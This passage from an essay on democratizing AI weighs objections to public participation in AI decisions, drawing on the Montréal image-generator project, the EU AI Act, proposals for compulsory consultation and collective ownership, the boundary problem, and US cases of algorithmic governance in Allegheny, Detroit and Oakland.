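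Their main answer is that the case for democratization rests primarily on reasons such as domination, which don't depend on better results. They accept that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination. In the terms Steingrüber and Baum use, the wrong-remedy objection can defeat only instrumental reasons for democracy, which depend on its consequences. If claimants demand a say because nobody should hold unaccountable power over them, pointing out that the fraud score would be just as biased afterwards doesn't answer them. But a city that promises its residents a less biased score has given an instrumental reason, so it owes them evidence that participation would reduce the bias.

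Lin finds that democratization's effect on injustice depends on its form. Helping more people build AI may do little good if they all start from the same pre-trained models and datasets, because their products can then repeat the same errors. If one company's hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, every other company's software may reject her too. Existing legislatures can also serve industry and the rich better than anyone else, so ordinary representative government is no guarantee against injustice.

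Lin is more hopeful about citizens' juries and similar panels. In 2019, Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two juries to consider how much accuracy AI systems should give up to be easier to explain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, ran a council in 2020 on technologies such as facial recognition. Lin cites research suggesting that moderators can reduce the advantage of powerful participants and that deliberation can help people overcome their biases. These findings are about deliberation in general. They give some reason to expect fairer decisions about AI, but they don't show that the resulting systems treat people more fairly. Much also depends on who chooses the jury's question, when it meets, and whether the government or company has to follow its advice.

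### A trial in Montréal

A project in Montréal shows how far the objections apply when organizers take participation seriously. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, describes two years of work with 30 community organizations on how an AI image generator should depict inclusive public spaces. The communities supplied 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. The project then collected 37,710 judgements comparing pairs of images and used them to retrain a version of Stable Diffusion to make it more likely to produce the kind of image people had preferred.

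In a later workshop, residents made 2,100 comparisons between images from the retrained model and images from the original. They preferred the retrained model in 700, the original in 300, and neither in 1,100. Residents therefore favoured the retrained model in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but in only a third of the total. Mushkani does not count the neutral answers as support for either model. Those answers may mean that residents were unsure what they valued, found the images too similar, or were tired.

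The project's design included paying participants and teaching them about AI, as Wielinga and Buijsman would recommend. But Mushkani acknowledges that recruiting through partner organizations may have missed residents with no connection to them. Payment helps people who have been invited, but it doesn't help unconnected residents get an invitation. Two years of work on one model would also be hard to repeat for every AI system a city buys.

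The charge of moral narrowness also has some support. Mushkani warns that choosing between images does not adequately test for harm, stereotyping or symbolic exclusion, and says these need a separate review. In related studies, Montréal residents who rated pictures of streets agreed more about some easily visible qualities than about inclusivity. Small-group discussion brought them closer together on some criteria. Mushkani cautions that people may have agreed because they were persuaded, or because they compromised, grew tired or stopped speaking up. That caution applies equally to the citizens' juries Lin favours.

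The residents had real influence over the criteria and the training data, and they changed the pictures a model produces. This did not repair injustices such as a street with no ramp, and it gave residents no authority over what the city builds. Mushkani says that any city adopting the approach must specify who can revise, pause or end its use of AI based on what residents report.

Company-run exercises raise the same issue. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI used public input to write principles for a language model, but the company kept control of the model. A forum post, *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, calls most processes of this kind superficial and cites Himmelreich for the point that they can look egalitarian without changing anything important. That is a good reason to distrust such exercises, but if they fail because participants have too little power,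 it could equally be a reason to give participants more.

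## Checking what existing institutions cover and how to make them more democratic

Before a city gives a public panel more power over an AI system, it should find out who already has that power. Himmelreich's redundancy objection is strongest where a new participatory body would completely duplicate an existing one. Residents would spend their time on decisions someone else is already entitled to make, and officials could follow whichever body gave the answer they preferred.

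The objection suggests checking, for any proposal, which body decides the matter now, under what authority, and what it leaves undecided. Suppose campaigners want a claimants' panel to hear complaints about the score a welfare office uses to flag possible fraud. If an appeals board can already order the office to reopen a case, the panel would duplicate it. But the board probably can't order the office to stop using the score, so a panel with that power would add to what the board does.

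Overlap between institutions can be useful. An appeal court reviews cases that a lower court has already decided, and people value it for that reason. A second body may be worth having if it is likely to catch what the first one misses. Anyone checking what an existing body covers also has to look at what it does in practice as well as what it has the power to do, because an appeals board that hasn't reopened a case in ten years covers very little.

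### What a law on AI leaves undecided

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted in 2024, is a good law to use for checking what existing institutions cover. The European Commission supervises companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and national authorities supervise most other systems. It is therefore clear who decides many questions and by what authority, but it is harder to tell which questions these institutions leave undecided.

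Wielinga and Buijsman think that EU citizens are not safe from domination through AI, even though they can all vote in countries that helped make the AI Act. Any such law, they argue, leaves room for choices that greatly affect people's lives. Their example is a law that allows generative AI only if its output carries a watermark identifying it as machine-made. Passing that law would not mean the public had decided that companies may replace their translators with watermarked AI.

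They draw a general rule from this. Anything that a democratically legitimate law forbids or explicitly allows needs no further democratization, at least in principle. A further democratic decision is necessary if AI gives some people a dominating influence over others and no law specifically allows it.

The example is convincing, but the rule is too demanding. No law specifically allows a publisher to replace its translators with cheaper ones abroad, yet few people would think the publisher needs a public decision first. Legislatures sometimes leave matters open on purpose. Other laws may cover the gap, since rules on dismissal, staff consultation and copyright can protect translators whether or not an AI law does. The check therefore has to include laws that aren't specifically about AI.

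A gap may remain after that search. For example, employment law might set how much notice the publisher must give, while nobody has decided whether the publisher should be free to automate the work at all. A parliament could decide that by ordinary statute, which would not count as democratizing AI in the sense Himmelreich opposes. The translator example is therefore a counterexample to the claim that existing law covers everything, but it doesn't show that a new participatory body should cover the rest.

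Wielinga and Buijsman's second reply is that a group may suffer domination even through systems the law explicitly allows, if the legislature gave too little weight to the group's needs when it made that law. Finding a statute is therefore no longer enough to pass the check. But a legislature that ignores claimants when it writes an AI law probably ignores them when it writes housing law too, so the reply supports reforming the legislature at least as much as adding a panel on AI.

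The Act also leaves companies and public offices much freedom over whom they consult. Maas and Moreno Inglés point to two of its recitals, the introductory passages that explain an EU law but do not create duties. One says that providers choosing how to manage a system's risks should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant". The other says that organizations assessing the impact of a high-risk system "could involve relevant stakeholders". If the fraud score counts as high-risk, the welfare office could assess its impact under these passages without speaking to any claimants, so a requirement to consult them would fill a gap.

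The redundancy objection is weakest where people's only protection is a company's promise. Maas and Moreno Inglés cite an argument by LaCroix and Mohseni (2022) that voluntary ethics guidelines create a social dilemma in which everyone is better off if all companies cooperate, but each company does better by staying out. If a platform has only promised to make its feed less addictive, the company still decides what to do and can break the promise. A regulator with the power to enforce the promise would not be redundant, and neither would a citizens' assembly with the same power, so the objection gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

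### Making the administration answer for its choices

No legislature can foresee every choice that an AI system will involve, so a check of existing institutions will find gaps in what they cover. Himmelreich's proposal to make agencies and officials more democratic responds to this kind of gap. Maas and Moreno Inglés quote him as wanting to address the "shortcomings of existing democratic institutions".

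The following examples, which do not come from his paper, illustrate what this could mean for the fraud score. The welfare office could publish its proposed cutoff and the expected errors, invite written objections, and give reasons when it rejects them. The city council could vote on the cutoff each year. A named official could answer the council's questions when the score goes wrong, and an independent auditor could have access to the data.

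None of this requires many participants. The office would still do most of the work, but it would have to explain its decisions to people who can overrule it. Inviting written objections is a form of participation, so the difference between this and what Himmelreich's opponents want is partly one of emphasis. The council's vote could also become a formality if councillors approve 40 cutoffs in one evening.

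The 2021 report on Dutch municipalities by Choi, van Eck and Hukshorn is a good test of the proposal. Wielinga and Buijsman use it in their argument about domination as an example of how civil servants develop algorithms at their own discretion.

Himmelreich's supporters can cite the same report. They can argue that a municipality's elected council already has the authority to decide on an algorithm, so if it never voted on one, the obvious remedy is to make it vote. Residents don't need a new assembly to take back a decision that their representatives could have made.

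The report can't settle the matter, because it covers who made the decisions and can't show what would happen if someone else made them. On Wielinga and Buijsman's account, council votes would be enough to end domination, but they would not guarantee a hearing for groups that the council tends to overlook. A city could start with the easier remedy, which is to have the council vote after seeing the error rates for different groups, and check whether claimants' objections ever change the result. If they never do, the case for giving claimants some power of their own becomes much stronger.

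### Legal powers and ownership

Maas and Moreno Inglés take up Himmelreich's remark about the shortcomings of democratic institutions and propose that the law make participation compulsory, so that developers can no longer choose whether to listen. Himmelreich might not welcome this remedy.

They don't think a statute should list which groups developers must consult, or how many people. Even hospitals in the same country differ in how they diagnose and treat patients, so a general list would suit few of them. Instead, they want the law to require an independent person or body, trained in involving stakeholders, to join the design process. This person or body would suggest whom to include and check that the developers considered those people's views. Developers would have to disclose what stakeholders told them and show how they used it, and stakeholders could contest the result.

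This is a sensible response to the problem that companies can ignore consultation, but much depends on details that Maas and Moreno Inglés leave open. If the developer pays the independent person, that person may be reluctant to object. Stakeholders also need someone who can hear their complaints and order changes. Maas and Moreno Inglés say elsewhere that real control would require the possibility of refusing a system altogether, but a right to contest how developers used one's comments doesn't provide that, so claimants could win every dispute about the fraud score's design and still be subject to it.

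The proposal is also closer to Himmelreich's than it looks, because an official appointed by law to supervise developers is part of an administrative institution. The remaining disagreement is over whether that official should mainly protect the public's interests or mainly ensure that members of the public take part.

Maas and Moreno Inglés's other remedy is to change who owns AI. They argue that a few companies control the computing power AI depends on, and that consultation doesn't change this. They cite a report that deals by Google, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. In her essay for Publix, Zimmermann similarly urges journalists and activists to ask who funds AI research, who owns the data and who decides what counts as progress, questions that a regulator examining one product at a time has little reason to ask.

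Maas and Moreno Inglés discuss several alternatives, including platform cooperatives, which are online services owned by their workers or users. Another is James Muldoon's "platform socialism", in which associations would own digital assets at local, regional, national or global level, and each asset would be managed at the smallest level possible. Maas and Moreno Inglés acknowledge that platform socialism still lacks a clear roadmap. They also mention organizations that use blockchains, which are shared digital records, to run members' votes.

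Furendal's *Collective ownership of AI* discusses two reasons for collective ownership. The first is that companies trained their systems on data that had been a kind of common resource, so justice requires that the public share in the value. The second is that democratic control may require collective ownership. A tax on AI profits could satisfy the first without giving anyone a vote. The second calls for actual control, which public ownership doesn't guarantee to ordinary people. Dutch public authorities, for example, already controlled how they used their fraud systems, but this did not give claimants a say. Changing the owner would probably make more difference to a social media feed, where the company's shareholders are the main obstacle to public control.

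### Who belongs to the group that decides

Both remedies need an answer to the boundary problem, the question of who should belong to the group that makes democratic decisions. William Chan, who teaches on AI and democracy at Cambridge, addresses it in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, a 2026 article listed on Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr William Chan* page. He quotes Himmelreich's remark that "The society that lives under AI is the global society", since companies can sell software anywhere. If everyone AI affects must help decide, the group could include most of the world.

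Chan compares several ways to decide who should have a say. The "all-affected" principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, which he considers impractical for AI companies. The "all-subjected" principle includes only those the deciding body can force to comply. Under this principle, if a government made citizens record their health in an app every week during a pandemic and prosecuted those who refused, citizens would have a claim to help decide about the app, but people who choose to use a company's app would not. Other approaches base inclusion on solidarity, meaning shared values or a shared identity, or on whether including more people would lead to better decisions and better-informed participants.

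Himmelreich concludes that companies may give their employees more say than outsiders over how they develop and oversee AI, because employees have more in common with one another and must follow the company's orders or risk their jobs. Outsiders can still contribute, for example by testing a product before its release, but their interest in the result does not entitle them to an equal vote. He also thinks companies can make better decisions without giving outsiders an equal vote, because staff can gather outsiders' views and make changes based on them.

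Chan then argues that the debate over outsiders distracts from a bigger problem, which is that employees who raise ethical concerns have little power over their own managers. He quotes a report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that many of the largest technology companies called for democratizing AI while dismissing members of their responsible-AI teams. If managers ignore their own specialists, they are unlikely to listen to a panel of outsiders. He therefore favours workplace democracy, which gives employees more control over the firm. Possible forms include works councils, worker ownership and the German system of codetermination, under which employees elect some members of a large company's supervisory board.

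Employees may care about profits too, especially if they receive a larger share of them. Chan calls this the most challenging objection to his view, and notes that a unanimous staff vote could make a harmful product seem more legitimate. In response, he proposes combining workplace democracy with democratic state control of technology firms, so that citizens can restrain a company even when its managers and employees agree.

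That combination is more plausible than workplace democracy alone, but the argument for putting employees first has a weakness. Suppose a company with 3,000 employees sells its fraud score to 40 cities, where the score affects 500,000 welfare claimants. The employees share an interest in keeping those contracts, so their solidarity is a reason to worry about claimants as well as a reason to let employees decide. The claimants are also subject to coercion, though by the welfare offices rather than the company. The all-subjected principle therefore gives them a strong claim to a say in how their city uses the score, even if it gives them no claim to a say in how the company is run.

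Workplace democracy could even make matters worse in the welfare office. Its employees are civil servants, and the complaint about the Dutch municipalities was that civil servants decided too much by themselves. More control over their workplace might protect a caseworker who objects to the score, but it wouldn't make the office accountable to the public.

State control also limits who has a say, because a government that regulates a platform answers to its citizens, while many of the platform's users may live abroad. Chan reasonably treats the question of who should be a full citizen as much wider than AI, but this leaves Himmelreich's worry about a global society partly unanswered, whichever institution a country chooses.

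### When institutions record public input and carry on

All these proposals assume that a better-designed institution would respond to what people tell it. Pandey and Saxena (2026) challenge this assumption in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. They argue that public bodies document participation in categories chosen beforehand, such as the number of meetings or common concerns, and so tend to leave out demands not to use the system at all. They call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify social life to administer it.

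Their evidence comes from 22 documents about three uses of AI by American public bodies. For each document, they asked whether it included community members' own words, how it described their contribution, where it placed their views, how it justified the decision, and what it left out. Both researchers coded the documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

The first case is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score families when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. But the participants named in an evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no evidence in the documents they studied that affected families took part, or that the county considered the objection that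 the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children.

In Detroit, the police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or council approval. Residents later opposed it at several hearings. One resident, Tawana Petty, objected that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract in 2020. In 2021 it passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. The ordinance exempts "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

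Oakland, California, did better. Its ordinance requires the council to approve surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must first consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a binding power to refuse, set in law in advance; an oversight body independent of the police; a burden of proof on the institution that wants the technology; and annual checks. Even so, the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to provide documents the commission requested.

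The Detroit evidence is less clear than Pandey and Saxena suggest. Their account of the 2020 vote relies on a report by a local radio station, WDET, which is weak evidence of how the council's own records treated Petty's testimony. In that report, a councilmember defended the contract by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. The council may have understood Petty's objection and disagreed with it rather than ignored it. Allegheny is the stronger example because the people with the most at stake there seem never to have entered the process. But we can't infer how often either thing happens from three cases that were picked because they differ.

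Pandey also co-wrote the defence of democratization by Zimmermann and colleagues, but the findings of his new work count against weak versions of both participation and institutional reform. They count against consultation that the institution organizes, records and is free to disregard, which gives some support to Himmelreich's doubts. They also count against reform that only makes officials keep fuller records, because an office can report on its meetings in detail and change nothing. Pandey and Saxena extend the criticism to Maas and Moreno Inglés, arguing that a law compelling developers to consult people still needs proof of consultation, so it may reward whatever is easiest to document.

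Himmelreich could cite Oakland as an example of his approach, since an elected council decides and the ordinance makes the administration accountable to it. His opponents could reply that the city created the commission only after residents organized against a surveillance centre at its port. Both would be right, because residents' pressure helped create the institution, and the institution gave their objections legal force without requiring all of them to attend every meeting.

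A city that followed Oakland's approach for its fraud score would need the council's approval before signing the contract, and the council would have to be free to refuse. The welfare office would have to show, at the start and again each year, that the benefits outweighed the harm to claimants. An independent commission would need paid staff and a right to the office's documents that a court could enforce quickly, because otherwise it could spend its first year trying to get the error rates.
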